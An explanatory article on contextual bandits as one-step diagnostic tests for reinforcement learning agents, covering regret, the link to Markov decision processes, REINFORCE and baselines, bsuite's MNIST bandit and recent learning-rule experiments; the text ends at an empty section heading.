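# Contextual bandits as a minimal test for reinforcement learning agents

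## What a contextual bandit is and what it leaves out of reinforcement learning

In a contextual bandit problem, an agent, here a computer program that makes choices, repeatedly sees a situation (the context), picks one action and receives a reward for that action. Its actions do not affect which situations it sees next. Choosing one advertisement for each page of a website is roughly this kind of problem. The page and the visitor's profile are the context, the advertisement is the action, and a click is the reward. Another example, from Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2025), is a clinical trial, where the context is what the doctor knows about the patient and the action is the treatment.

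Reinforcement learning studies agents that learn from rewards, usually over long sequences of decisions in which each action changes what comes next. Researchers use contextual bandits to test new learning rules and network architectures for such agents. In a contextual bandit, the agent still has to learn from partial feedback, but it doesn't have to work out which of many earlier actions led to a late reward. Researchers disagree about how informative a good result on such a test is, and their disagreement centers on which parts of reinforcement learning the bandit keeps and which it leaves out.

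The name comes from "one-armed bandit", a slang term for a slot machine. In the older multi-armed bandit problem, a gambler faces several machines with unknown payouts and has no context. The National Academy of Sciences (2024), in its memoir of the statistician Herbert Robbins, credits him with creating this area of research. In *Some Aspects of the Sequential Design of Experiments*, Robbins (1952) imagined two coins of unknown bias and a dollar for every head, and measured a playing rule by the money it loses per toss because the player doesn't know which coin is better. Staying with a coin after a head and switching after a tail loses at most 17.2 cents a toss in the long run, whereas picking a coin at random and sticking to it can lose 50 cents. He also gave a rule whose average loss shrinks to zero. Under this rule, the player tosses each coin at fixed, increasingly rare times regardless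 of the results so far, and otherwise tosses the coin with the better average. Michael Woodroofe introduced contexts in a 1979 paper on clinical trials, according to the survey *From Ads to Interventions*. Langford and Zhang, who wanted to match advertisements to web pages, introduced the term "contextual bandits" in 2008 in *The Epoch-Greedy Algorithm for Contextual Multi-armed Bandits*. Older papers call the same problem associative reinforcement learning, or bandits with side information.

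### One round, step by step

Langford and Zhang start from a probability distribution over contexts and rewards together. With K possible actions, a round runs as follows.

1. The environment draws a context x and a full list of rewards, r(x, 1) to r(x, K), one for every action. The draw is independent of all earlier rounds.
2. The agent observes x but none of the rewards.
3. The agent samples an action a from its policy π(a | x), the rule (often a neural network) that gives the probability of each action in each context.
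4. The environment reveals r(x, a). The other K − 1 rewards stay hidden for good.

Researchers call the last step bandit feedback. *A Contextual Bandit Bake-off* (Bietti, Agarwal and Langford, 2018) illustrates it with a system that recommends one film to a user and observes only whether the user clicks on that film. The system learns nothing about how the user would have responded to another film. The agent therefore has a reason to explore, that is, to choose some actions for what it can learn from them and not only for the reward it expects. A greedy agent, which always takes the action it currently estimates to be best, may settle on a mediocre one because it never learns what rewards the others give.

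The first step contains the most important assumption for what follows. In Murphy's formulation, the probability of the next context does not depend on the previous context or the agent's action. The agent's actions do not change the world outside it, but they do affect what it learns and therefore how well it can choose a hundred rounds later.

This assumption does not hold exactly in some real applications. In *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems*, Bottou, Peters and colleagues (2012) studied the system that places advertisements on Microsoft's search engine Bing. They point out that showing too many irrelevant advertisements can train users to ignore advertisements or drive them to a competing site. The advertisements shown today therefore affect who visits later and how they respond. Someone who models advertising as a bandit chooses to neglect this effect, which is sometimes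 a reasonable simplification.

### A small example, and regret

Take two contexts, A and B, which are equally likely, and two actions with fixed payoffs.

| | Action 1 | Action 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Context A | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| Context B | 0.2 | 0.9 |

The best policy takes action 1 in A and action 2 in B, and earns an average of (0.7 + 0.9) / 2 = 0.8 a round. An agent that cannot see the context, or has not learned to use it, does best by always taking action 2, which earns (0.4 + 0.9) / 2 = 0.65. Choosing at random earns 0.55. Using the context therefore adds up to 0.15 a round, which an agent in a plain multi-armed bandit cannot gain because it has no context to use.

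The standard measure of performance is regret, the reward lost over the whole run compared with the best policy. Over T rounds, with π⋆ for the best policy,

Regret(T) = Σₜ₌₁ᵀ ( r(xₜ, π⋆(xₜ)) − r(xₜ, aₜ) ).

Over 1,000 rounds of the example, choosing at random has an expected regret of 250, and always taking action 2 has an expected regret of 150. Any agent that stops improving short of the best policy keeps accumulating regret at a steady rate. An agent that learns well incurs most of its regret early, and its regret curve then flattens. Theorists therefore look for bounds on regret that grow more slowly than T, because under such a bound the average regret per round goes to zero, as it did for Robbins's second rule.

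In *Taming the Monster* (2014), as in most of this literature, π⋆ is the policy with the highest expected reward, which may differ from the policy that did best on the T contexts that came up. When rewards are noisy, a lucky agent can therefore have negative regret over a short run. Regret also depends on the set of policies from which π⋆ is chosen. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) compares the agent with the best policy in a class fixed in advance, of which the class of all policies is a special case. *Fast Best-in-Class Regret for Contextual Bandits* (2025) uses the same kind of benchmark. If the class contains only policies that ignore the context, always taking action 2 has zero regret in the example, even though it earns 0.15 less per round than an agent could by using the context.

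### From one decision to many

The standard model of sequential reinforcement learning is the Markov decision process, or MDP. Zhang, Ji and Du (2020), in *Is Reinforcement Learning More Difficult Than Bandits?*, use a version with episodes of fixed length, which has six ingredients:

- a set of states S, which play the part of contexts;
- a set of actions A;
- a transition function P(s′ | s, a), the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′;
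- a reward for each state and action, with average r(s, a);
- a horizon H, the number of decisions in one episode;
- a distribution μ from which the environment draws the first state.

The transition function is the new part. Because of it, the agent cannot judge an action by its immediate reward and must also count what the next state will let it earn. The Bellman equation expresses this. Write Qₕ(s, a) for the total reward the agent can expect from decision h onward if it takes action a in state s and chooses as well as possible afterwards, and Vₕ(s) for the largest of these values over all actions. Then

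Qₕ(s, a) = r(s, a) + Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) Vₕ₊₁(s′),

with the value after the last decision equal to zero. An agent that knows neither P nor r can still use this equation. It puts its current estimate of the next state's value on the right-hand side and updates its estimate of Q on the left. This habit of updating one estimate from another is called bootstrapping, and the errors of the one estimate pass into the other.

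Now set H = 1. The value after the first decision is zero by definition, so the sum disappears and Q₁(s, a) = r(s, a). The transition function has nothing left to do. Each episode consists of one state drawn from μ, one action and one reward, which is one round of a contextual bandit. Zhang and colleagues state the consequence: in this case it is enough to act myopically and take the action with the highest immediate reward. (Whether the longer horizon also makes a problem need more data is a separate question, and a surprisingly delicate one.)

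The example shows that the transition function can change which action is best. Suppose every episode starts in A and the rewards are the same as before. Action 1 gives a reward of 0.7 and ends the episode. Action 2 gives 0.4 and leads to B, where the agent makes one more choice, for a reward of 0.2 or 0.9. Action 2 in A is now worth 0.4 + 0.9 = 1.3, so it is the better first action, although it was the worse one in the bandit. An agent that keeps its bandit policy gets 0.6 less reward per episode than the best policy.

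There is a further complication which the bandit lacks altogether. The figure of 1.3 assumes that the agent will play well in B. If it has not learned B yet and takes action 1 there, going to B is worth only 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6, and it would do better to take the 0.7 and stop. The break-even point is low in this case, since taking action 2 in B more than one time in seven makes the trip worthwhile. But the general point holds: in an MDP the right action in one state depends on what the agent does in others, so its estimates for A go out of date whenever its behaviour in B improves. In a contextual bandit the best action in A stays the best action in A, however badly the agent behaves in B. (A neural network may still mix the two contexts up, because it uses the same weights for both, but that is a fact about the network.)

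In the sequential version, the agent's actions also affect which contexts it sees. An agent that always takes action 1 in A never sees B, so it can't discover that B gives a reward of 0.9, whereas in the bandit half of all rounds show context B whatever the agent does.

Many papers also multiply later rewards by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 for each step of delay. Murphy notes that with γ = 0 the agent is completely myopic. In the example, the agent should first take the 0.7 if γ is below 1/3 and go to B if γ is above 1/3. A low discount factor thus makes the best choice of action in an MDP more like that in a bandit, though the actions still affect which states follow.

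Bandit regret doesn't measure how an agent's actions affect the contexts it meets later. Some theory drops the assumption that contexts are independent draws. In *Beyond UCB* (2020), an adversary may choose the contexts, even in response to the agent's earlier behaviour, but regret still compares the agent with π⋆ on the contexts that actually came up. The agent that takes action 1 in A every time therefore has zero bandit regret, because it took the action with the higher immediate reward in each context it met. Zhang and colleagues measure regret for an MDP as the gap between the best possible total and the agent's expected total from the same starting state. By that measure, the agent loses 0.6 an episode. Low bandit regret is evidence that an agent picks well among the actions available in each context, but when its actions influence the contexts, it doesn't show whether they have led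 the agent to contexts where only low rewards are available.

The contextual bandit is easier to understand when compared with the plain multi-armed bandit and with supervised classification, in which a program learns from examples that come with the correct answer, or label.

| Problem | What the agent sees before it acts | Does it learn what the other actions would have paid? | Do its actions change the next state? |
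|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised classification | An example | Yes, the label settles it | No |
| Plain multi-armed bandit | Nothing | No | No |
| Contextual bandit | A context | No | No |
| MDP | A state | No | Yes |

A contextual bandit differs from supervised classification only in its feedback, since the agent sees the reward only for the action it chose. It differs from an MDP only in that actions do not affect later contexts. Much of its appeal as a test comes from being one change away from each of these problems.

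### Temporal and structural credit assignment

When H = 1, the agent does not face temporal credit assignment, the problem of working out which earlier actions caused a later reward. *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (2026) illustrates this problem with the usual example, a game of chess with a reward of +1, −1 or 0 at the end. The winner cannot attribute the win to the last move, and the reward does not show which earlier moves deserve credit.

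*A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues, 2023) traces the credit assignment problem to Marvin Minsky, who asked in 1961 how to distribute the credit for a success among the many decisions that went into it. The survey includes a small MDP in which the agent chooses between two actions in every state, and the first choice alone determines whether the episode ends in a reward. The later actions are closer in time to the reward but have no influence on it, so an agent that credits its last action would credit one that had no effect. The agent therefore has to deal with the delay and also work out which actions affected the reward.

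In a one-step task, the reward follows a single action, so the agent doesn't have to work out which of several actions produced it. Some credit assignment remains, though. Suppose the website composes each advertisement from a headline and a picture, and a visitor clicks. The agent still has to find out whether the headline or the picture led to the click, and which of the many weights in its network to change as a result. This is structural credit assignment, which Tavakoli's *On structural and temporal credit assignment in reinforcement learning* defines as assigning credit for the outcome of an action to the component structures or internal decisions behind it. Pignatelli and colleagues use the term more narrowly, for credit to the individual parameters of a neural network. A contextual bandit keeps the structural problem under either definition, and the problem can be hard when the network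 is large or the action has several parts.

The line between assigning credit to time steps and assigning it to parts of a network depends partly on how one draws the system. Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, deals with delayed rewards by unfolding a network in time. He copies the network once for every time step, so that an episode of k steps becomes a single pass through one large network with a single reward at the end. Finding which step earned the reward then means finding which part of the large network did. A learning rule can therefore treat a single action with ten components much like an episode of ten actions. The two still differ because the environment responds between the actions of an episode but not between the components of a single action.

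### The policy gradient in its one-step form

The same paper by Williams is the source of REINFORCE, the basic policy gradient method. A policy gradient method raises the probability of actions that did better than expected and lowers that of actions that did worse. Williams first set it out for tasks with immediate reward in which the environment chooses each input independently of the past. This is a contextual bandit in all but name. After each round, every weight w in the network changes by

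Δw = α (r − b) ∂ ln π(a | x) / ∂w.

Here α is a small step size and r is the reward received. The baseline b is typically an estimate of the expected reward in this context, in which case r − b is the advantage. The last factor is the direction to move w to make the chosen action more likely. The update moves w in that direction if the advantage is positive and in the opposite direction if it is negative.

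The rule works without the hidden rewards. The expected reward in context x is the sum over actions of π(a | x) r(x, a). Its gradient is the sum of r(x, a) ∂π(a | x)/∂w, and since ∂π/∂w equals π times ∂ ln π/∂w, this is the sum of π(a | x) r(x, a) ∂ ln π(a | x)/∂w. That sum is an average over the agent's own random choices, so the value of r(x, a) ∂ ln π(a | x)/∂w for one sampled action is an unbiased estimate of the gradient. Subtracting a baseline b from the reward doesn't change the average, because the probabilities of all actions add up to 1 and the gradient of a constant is zero. Williams's theorem requires only that b not depend on the action just sampled, given the context and the weights.

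The running example shows what the baseline is for. Suppose a single weight w controls the agent's choice in context A, the probability of action 1 is 1 / (1 + e⁻ʷ), and w starts at 0, so both actions have probability 0.5. The factor ∂ ln π/∂w is then +0.5 after action 1 and −0.5 after action 2. Without a baseline (b = 0, and leaving out α), w changes by +0.35 after action 1 and by −0.20 after action 2. The average change, 0.075, is the true gradient, but half of all updates lower w when it should rise, because action 2's reward is positive and the rule therefore reinforces it. With b = 0.55, the average reward in A, the advantages are +0.15 for action 1 and −0.15 for action 2, and either action changes w by +0.075. Every update now equals the true gradient. This doesn't happen in real problems with noisy rewards and many actions, but the baseline helps there for the same reason.

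Williams could not derive which baseline is best, but he reported from extensive experiments that one that adapts to recent rewards can greatly speed up learning. He also pointed to a failure unrelated to delay. Without a baseline, a simple two-action version of the rule always ends up choosing only one action, and with some probability it is the worse one, even though the rule's average update is always in the right direction. A run of bad luck early on makes the rule choose the better action rarely, so few later rewards can correct this.

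For delayed rewards, the rule needs only a small change. At the end of the episode, the agent applies the same r − b to every action it took. Williams observes that this spreads credit or blame uniformly over all past times, and he found it especially slow. In the two-step version of the example, an agent that still chooses at random everywhere expects 0.825 from A. Suppose it takes action 2 in A, which is right, and then action 1 in B, which is a mistake. It earns 0.6 in total, so with a baseline of 0.825 both choices receive an advantage of −0.225, and the update penalizes the correct choice in A because of the mistake in B. In another episode it makes both choices well and earns 1.3, so both receive +0.475. The average advantage of action 2 in A is +0.125, which is correct, but the agent needs many episodes to average out noise that comes only from its own later choices. The one-step task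 removes this noise and leaves the rest of the rule unchanged.

### How a labelled dataset becomes a bandit

Experimenters rarely have access to a live website, so they usually build contextual bandits from labelled data. In the method Bietti and colleagues describe, each example, such as an image, is a context, and the possible labels are the actions. The program hides the correct label y, lets the agent choose a label a, and assigns a loss of 0 if a = y and 1 otherwise. This is equivalent to a reward of 1 for a correct label and 0 for a wrong one. If an example has several correct labels, choosing any of them counts as correct. DeepMind's test suite for agents includes a bandit of this kind built from MNIST, a collection of images of handwritten digits.

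The change takes away a lot of information. A classifier that mistakes a 7 for a 1 learns that the image was a 7, while the bandit agent learns only that it was not a 1, which leaves nine candidates. An untrained agent that guesses at random among ten digits is right one time in ten, so it learns very little from most of its early rounds.

An agent can fill in the missing rewards with estimates that are correct on average. Langford and Zhang let the agent choose uniformly at random among K actions for a while, multiply the reward it receives by K, and enter zero for every action it did not take. In context A of the example, with two actions, a round with action 1 gives estimates of 1.4 and 0, and a round with action 2 gives 0 and 0.8. The averages are 0.7 and 0.4, the true payoffs. If the agent does not choose uniformly, it divides the reward by the probability of the action it took. Every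 action then has an estimated reward in every round, so any supervised method can run on the data. The estimates are noisy, however, and Bietti and colleagues warn that they can vary greatly when the chosen action had a small probability.

The experimenter, unlike the agent, can compute the reward for every action in every round, and can train an ordinary classifier on the same data for comparison. Neither is possible on a live website. Bietti and colleagues used this to run bandit algorithms on more than 500 datasets, where earlier evaluations had mostly used a handful. They also tried adding a constant to all the losses, so that right and wrong answers had losses of −1 and 0, for example, instead of 0 and 1. This leaves the best policy unchanged but affects the noise in the estimates, for much the same reason that a baseline matters in REINFORCE.

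Bandits made this way are simpler than the general problem. Bietti and colleagues acknowledge that their set-up avoids some complications of real settings, such as rewards that drift over time. Also, when each example has one correct label, an agent that knows how the task was built can infer from a reward of 1 that every other action would have earned 0, so a correct guess is as informative as the label itself. The feedback is partial only when the agent is wrong, so as the agent improves, its situation comes to resemble ordinary supervised learning.

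## The case for one-step tests as diagnostics

The main argument for testing agents on contextual bandits is that a failure is informative. A contextual bandit is an MDP with a horizon of one, so any agent meant for MDPs in general should be able to learn one. If it can't, it has a basic problem that a longer task won't fix. A pass is much less informative, since an agent can do well on a bandit without being able to handle delayed rewards. Defenders of one-step tests usually accept this and compare them to unit tests, which programmers use to check one small piece of a program before running the whole.

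A bandit made from labelled data also has practical advantages. The experimenter knows the best action for every image, and so knows exactly how far the agent falls short, whereas nobody may know the best possible score in a hard game. A run can take minutes, so it can be repeated many times. A fault also has fewer possible causes, because there is no discounting or bootstrapping and the agent's actions don't change which images it sees.

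Having few places to look matters because faults in deep reinforcement learning systems often cause unexpected behaviour without any error message, as Bouchoucha and colleagues (2024) point out in a paper on the debugging tool RLExplorer. If a programmer gets the sign of the advantage wrong, for example, the program runs normally while the agent learns to avoid the right answers. *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* (2025) argues that researchers still judge agents mostly by reward curves, which makes it hard to diagnose an algorithm. The paper's remedy is to study agents closely in a large, open-ended foraging world. A one-step test instead makes the task so small that a bad reward curve has few possible explanations.

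### The Behaviour Suite

DeepMind's Behaviour Suite, or bsuite, is a well-known collection of tests based on this reasoning. Osband, Doron and colleagues (2019), in *Behaviour Suite for Reinforcement Learning*, wanted it to be a clean stepping stone to harder reinforcement learning problems, as MNIST had been in image recognition. They say an efficient agent must handle exploration, generalization (learning efficiently from the data it collects) and long-term consequences (effects beyond the current step) at the same time. An image bandit involves generalization and some exploration, but no long-term consequences.

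An experiment in the suite should meet five criteria:

- targeted: doing well on it corresponds to a key issue in reinforcement learning;
- simple: it leaves out confounding factors;
- challenging: it pushes agents beyond their normal range;
- scalable: it shows how performance changes as the problem grows, and not just how an agent does on one environment;
- fast: it takes under 30 minutes from launch to results on an ordinary processor.

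A complete run with DQN, a standard deep reinforcement learning agent, cost under six dollars at 2019 prices.

The suite opens with five "basic" tasks, which check for competence that every general agent should have. Two are one-step tasks: a plain bandit with fixed payoffs between 0 and 1, and the MNIST bandit, in which the agent names the digit in an image and receives +1 if right and −1 if wrong. The MNIST bandit runs for 10,000 episodes with each of 20 random seeds (starting points for the random number generator) and has the tags "basic" and "generalization". The other three are short sequential tasks: Catch, Cartpole (balancing a pole on a moving cart) and Mountain Car (driving an underpowered car up a hill).

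The score rescales regret so that a random agent gets 0 and a perfect one gets 1. Random guessing among ten digits earns 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8 per episode on average, and perfect play earns 1, so an agent that is right in a fraction p of all episodes scores (p − 0.1) / 0.9. DQN chose at random 5% of the time in these runs, so its expected score could not exceed 0.95 even if it had known every digit from the start. Early mistakes count as much as late ones, so a low score can come from learning slowly or from not learning at all, and the experimenter has to look at the learning curve to tell which.

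Osband and colleagues repeat the five basic tasks with Gaussian noise in the rewards. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, 0.3, 1, 3 or 10, and each level gets four seeds. At the highest level, the noise is five times the gap between the rewards for right and wrong answers. An agent that could already tell the digits apart would still have to learn which label goes with which digit. With 100 pairs of digit and label, 10,000 episodes would allow about 100 tries of each. Averaging 100 rewards would reduce the noise to a standard deviation of 1, against a gap of 2. A real agent also has to learn to recognize the digits, so failing at this level is hardly a sign of a fault. The noise level at which an agent's performance collapses is more useful to know, though small differences mean little with four seeds per level.

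Another set of repeats multiplies the rewards by 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 or 100. The best policy stays the same, but in a rule such as REINFORCE each update is proportional to the advantage, so multiplying all rewards by 100 has the same effect as multiplying the step size by 100. Adam, an optimizer that divides each update by the recent size of the gradient, mostly cancels this effect. In a comparison of optimizers for DQN, Osband and colleagues found that plain gradient descent did worse than Adam in every category, and particularly badly on generalization and scale. Practitioners' manuals also cover reward scale. For example, PyTorch's *Debugging RL* includes checking that rewards are normalized, since large rewards outweigh small ones.

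Counting these repeats, 15 of the suite's 23 experiments are versions of the basic tasks, and six of those 15 are one-step tasks. The other eight experiments test exploration, credit assignment and memory.

Osband and colleagues argue that such small tasks are useful even to teams with much bigger aims. Suppose a team tries to improve its agent at a hard game through better exploration, and the new agent does no better. The change may not have improved exploration, or poor exploration may not have been the problem. A run that takes days and costs thousands of dollars may not show which. A quick run of the suite might show that the agent can't assign credit over more than 20 steps, and the team would then know what to work on.

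The suite is seven years old, and some recent papers use only parts of it. *Agentick* (2026), a newer benchmark, lists it among related work as an example of the diagnostic approach. *EUBRL* (2025) uses only its sequential exploration task, Deep Sea. *Bayesian Neural Networks via Dirichlet Process Priors on the Data-Generating Distribution* (2026) also uses Deep Sea, but takes its contextual bandit from another source.

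Many bandit papers test their methods on the MNIST bandit, according to *Contextual Bandit Optimization with Pre-Trained Neural Networks* (2025). Osband still uses it to examine new learning rules, including the one in *Delightful Policy Gradient* (2026). The runs in *Does This Gradient Spark Joy?* (2026) last 10,000 steps of 100 images each, or a million rounds, which is a hundred times as many as in bsuite. A wrong label also earns 0 instead of bsuite's −1. Results on "the MNIST bandit" from different papers are therefore often not comparable.

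### A diagnostic ladder

A single test can show that an agent has a problem, but rarely where the problem starts. An experimenter can find out by training the same network on a short series of increasingly difficult tasks and noting the first one it fails.

| Task | What is new | Likely causes of a first failure here | What remains undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits with full labels | Nothing | Faulty data, an unsuitable network, or a learning rule that fails at structural credit assignment | Which of these it is, and whether the agent could learn from rewards |
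| The same digits with bandit feedback | The agent sees only the reward for its own choice | A wrong sign or baseline, updates too noisy for the step size, or too little exploration | Which of these it is, and whether more rounds would help |
| Catch | Several moves come before one reward | Faults in discounting, bootstrapping, temporal credit assignment or the handling of episode ends | Which of these it is, and how the agent would do over longer horizons |

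The ladder works only if little else changes between the runs. Catch shows the agent a small grid instead of a digit, but bsuite's code can resize any task's observations to the format a network expects. Someone testing a new learning rule should also use that rule in the full-label run. If they instead train that run with backpropagation, the standard method of working out how each weight affects the error, success shows only that the network can represent the answer.

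Replacing labels with rewards weakens the learning signal even without noise. If the network assigns probability p to the right label, the usual update with labels raises that label's score in proportion to 1 − p and lowers each wrong label's score in proportion to its probability. With a reward of 1 or 0, the exact policy gradient points in the same direction but is p times as long. An untrained agent with p = 0.1 therefore moves a tenth as far as it would with labels, and it learns least from the images it finds hardest. An agent that passes with labels and fails with rewards may have no bug and just need a larger step size or more time.

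*Target Policy Optimization* (Kaddour, 2026) adds a test that separates this effect from noise. The agent faces 100 unrelated contexts and receives exact gradients, so there is no sampling noise and the methods differ only in how much they update on easy and hard contexts. At p = 0.1, where labels give a weight of 1, GRPO (a policy gradient method popular for training language models) gives 0.33 and Kaddour's method gives 0.73. The MNIST bandit then adds a neural network and sampled actions. Kaddour's method calculates how probable each sampled action should become, then trains the policy toward those probabilities, and reaches an error rate of 2.9%. Using an ordinary policy gradient update instead, with the same samples and standardized rewards, raises the error to 7.2%. Only the form of the update changed, so it must account for the difference. This would be harder to establish in a long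 game.

*ART of PIV* (2026) gives a practical example of changing only the feedback. Its agent looks at a pair of images of a moving fluid and picks one of several programs to estimate the flow. One version of the agent learns from a label that gives the best program for each pair, another from the errors of all the programs, and a third, the bandit version, only from the error of the program it ran. All three do better than always using a single program. With the largest sets of programs, the bandit version does worse than the other two, which is unsurprising because it gets a smaller share of the errors when there are more programs.

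In Catch, a block falls down a grid ten rows high and five columns wide, and the agent moves along the bottom row to be under the block when it lands. The block's column is random, so even an agent that moves at random catches one block in five and is rewarded often. If an agent learned the digits from rewards but fails at Catch, the delay between moves and reward is a more likely cause than a lack of exploration.

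Programmers use even smaller tasks to narrow down the causes. In the simplest of AgileRL's *Probe Environments*, part of a software library, every action earns a reward of 1, and the code includes the correct value for the agent to learn. Another common task has two steps and gives a reward only at the end. If an agent learns the right value in the one-step task but not in the two-step task, its discounting is probably broken. Similar series of tests now exist for language-model agents. AgileRL's *LLM Probe Environments* progress from a fixed answer to one that depends on the prompt, then to arithmetic, and finally to navigation over several turns. *RAGEN* (2025) uses a two-choice bandit, two grid puzzles and a simulated web shop.

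### Immediate-reward tests before deep learning

The practice is much older than bsuite. In *Associative Search Network* (1981), Andrew Barto, Richard Sutton and Peter Brouwer described a memory that learns which output to give for each input without a "teacher" to supply the right one. It tries outputs and searches for the one with the best payoff. They presented it as combining pattern recognition with function optimization, and tested it in computer simulations. An agent needs the same two abilities in a contextual bandit, where it must recognize the context and find the best action by trial.

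Barto and Anandan (1985), in *Pattern-Recognizing Stochastic Learning Automata*, called such problems associative reinforcement learning tasks. They proposed a learning rule and proved that it achieves a form of optimal performance. Its special cases include one family of methods for supervised classification and another for learning from rewards without context. A 1991 paper by V. Gullapalli, listed in *ALL Publications, 1978-1993* from Barto's laboratory, compares supervised and reinforcement learning methods on a single task.

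In 1992, Williams also studied immediate rewards before delayed ones, so he found the fault that REINFORCE has without a baseline in a task with no delay. Someone who first saw that fault in a long game might well have blamed the delay.

### A sparse network with synthetic gradients

Zhang, Tang and Koyejo (2026), in *Is Backpropagation Optimal?*, use the MNIST bandit to test a different way of training a network. Backpropagation sends feedback from the output back through every layer, and any noise in it reaches every neuron. With synthetic gradients, each neuron learns to predict, from its own inputs, the feedback it will receive, and the neurons before it learn from this prediction. The prediction draws on many past examples, so it is less noisy than the feedback itself, but it may be biased. Bootstrapping involves the same trade-off. The method mixes the two signals,

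feedback = λ × backpropagated gradient + (1 − λ) × synthetic gradient,

and each neuron adjusts its own λ between 0 and 1 to balance noise against bias.

Their theory predicts when synthetic gradients should help. Suppose each neuron's inputs contain everything needed to predict its average feedback. Ideal synthetic gradients then estimate the gradient with a lower mean squared error than backpropagation if the feedback is uncertain because rewards are noisy, neurons behave randomly or each neuron sees only part of the previous layer. Without any such source of uncertainty, no unbiased method has a lower error than backpropagation. Bandit feedback is uncertain because it depends on which action the agent samples. Classification with clean labels in a densely connected network has none of these sources of uncertainty, which Zhang, Tang and Koyejo think is why earlier results with synthetic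 gradients were disappointing.

They made the test noisier still by flipping the reward with probability 0.4 during training. A right answer then earns 0.6 on average and a wrong one 0.4, so the gap shrinks from 1 to 0.2. Their network, SparseNet, has five layers of 200 neurons, and each neuron takes input from only five neurons in the layer before, chosen at random. They compared it with the same network under ordinary backpropagation, and with a dense network of five layers whose width of 745 gives it a matching number of parameters. All three trained for 1,500 steps of 64 images, or 96,000 rounds, with six seeds. Each had the learning rate (the step size of its updates) that suited it best:

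| Network | Training | Learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| SparseNet | Synthetic and backpropagated gradients mixed | 0.005 |
| SparseNet | Backpropagation | 0.001 |
| Dense network | Backpropagation | 0.00002 |

SparseNet with mixed gradients learned fastest, judged by rewards without flips. Its advantage was clearest with noisy rewards and sparse connections, as the theory predicts. The comparison between the two SparseNets is more informative because only the training method differs. The dense network differs in both wiring and training, and matching the number of parameters doesn't separate the effects of the two.

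The best learning rates differ by a factor of up to 250, so a single rate for all three would have put at least one at a serious disadvantage. But separate tuning makes it harder to know how much of a result comes from the tuning. *Delightful Policy Gradient under Distributed Friction* (2026) instead gives every method in its MNIST test the same learning rate and an ideal baseline, which the experimenter computes from the hidden labels. Differences in the results then can't come from one method having a better baseline, though the shared learning rate may still suit some methods more than others.

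Zhang, Tang and Koyejo also report a smaller comparison at a shared rate of 0.001, with λ fixed at 0.5 and three seeds. After 1,000 steps, the average reward was 0.60 with synthetic gradients and 0.52 with backpropagation. Synthetic gradients also had a mean squared error about 18 times lower. The shared rate suited backpropagation best in the main experiment, so tuning is unlikely to explain the gain. This makes the smaller comparison better evidence for the method than the main one, despite having fewer seeds. Training the predictors on ten fresh batches per step raised the reward to 0.82 but used far more data, so it shows that better predictions help, not that the agent can learn from fewer examples.

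The one-step task also made it possible to check an assumption of the theory directly. With ten actions and known labels, averaging over every action gives the exact mean gradient at each neuron. In an untrained SparseNet, the neurons' predictions had a cosine similarity of 0.52 to 0.61 with these exact gradients, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 means no relation, so the assumption holds only roughly. Computing the exact average would be impractical in the maze tasks that followed, where an episode lasts up to 80 steps.

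In those tasks, the agent sees only the adjacent squares of a small maze and must escape it or visit every square. Synthetic gradients helped most when each update used few episodes. But this result required a schedule that relies more on backpropagation at earlier time steps, because bias would otherwise build up over the episode. This problem had not appeared in the bandit task. Training SparseNet on the same digits with full labels would also help show how much of its slowness under backpropagation comes from the sparse wiring and how much from the noisy rewards.

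### Brain-inspired learning rules

One-step tests suit many brain-inspired learning rules. In a three-factor rule, the connection between two neurons changes according to the activity of both and a reward signal sent to the whole network. A bandit provides this signal. *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* (2026) lists "no deep credit assignment" as the limit of these rules, meaning that they do not compute how neurons in early layers contributed to the result. This limit is structural, so it should appear in a bandit as well as in a long task.

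García Fernández, Ahmad and van Gerven (2025), in *Noise-based reward-modulated learning*, try to overcome it with noise. Their network processes each input twice, once normally and once with small random disturbances to its neurons. Each weight then changes in proportion to

δ × ξ × ρ × x,

where δ is the reward minus a running average of recent rewards, ξ is the (rescaled) disturbance to the neuron, ρ is the amount by which all the disturbances together changed the log-probability of the chosen action, and x is the input to the weight. If the disturbances made the action more likely and the reward was better than expected, the rule makes the network more like its disturbed version. An older rule, reward-modulated Hebbian learning, leaves out ρ, so its updates don't depend on whether the disturbances had any effect on the action.

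García Fernández and colleagues tested both rules, along with backpropagation, first on a task with immediate rewards and then on two with delayed rewards, using five runs for each. In the immediate-reward task, the agent moves around a ring toward a target and earns more the closer it is. Each move changes the next position, so this isn't strictly a bandit, but the move with the best immediate reward is also the best in the long run. The new rule performed about as well as backpropagation on all three tasks, and the older rule did far worse. Since the older rule failed even with immediate rewards, delay cannot be its only problem. It struggled again with two or three hidden layers, but these deeper networks were run only on the delayed tasks, so the effects of depth and delay are hard to separate. Testing the same deep networks on an image bandit would have separated them.

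Other recent rules have been tested only with full labels. *Guiding Sparse Neural Networks with Neurobiological Principles to Elicit Biologically Plausible Representations* (2026) measures classification accuracy on MNIST and on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. *Building Supervision into Hebbian Plasticity through Spike Agreement* (2026) includes a bandit-like reward of +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, but its update also depends on the output neuron for the correct class. The rule therefore needs the label and could not learn from clicks on a live website, where nobody can supply the right answer.

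## The case that one-step tests miss the main difficulty

An agent can pass every one-step test and still be unable to handle much of what makes reinforcement learning hard. Textbooks introduce the contextual bandit, under its older name of associative search, as a stage between the plain bandit and the full problem. In the full problem, actions affect the next situation as well as the reward. On this view, the main difficulty is that effect on the next situation, which a bandit test leaves out.

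Some of the best evidence for this view comes from people who also built one-step tests. Osband and colleagues, whose suite includes the MNIST bandit, describe reinforcement learning as an extension of the contextual bandit to problems with long-term consequences. They also argue that an agent must consider how its actions position it to learn more later. Pignatelli and colleagues consider it crucial to solve temporal credit assignment, a problem that bandits remove. *PBSD* (2026) similarly argues that, for language-model agents, long tasks differ from single-turn tasks because they involve many different steps whose relevance often becomes clear only in hindsight.

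The bsuite experiments Umbrella Length, Deep Sea and Memory Length measure these difficulties. Each has an adjustable episode length and is essentially a bandit when that length is one. Increasing the length therefore shows how well an agent that can handle one step handles longer episodes.

### Delayed consequences

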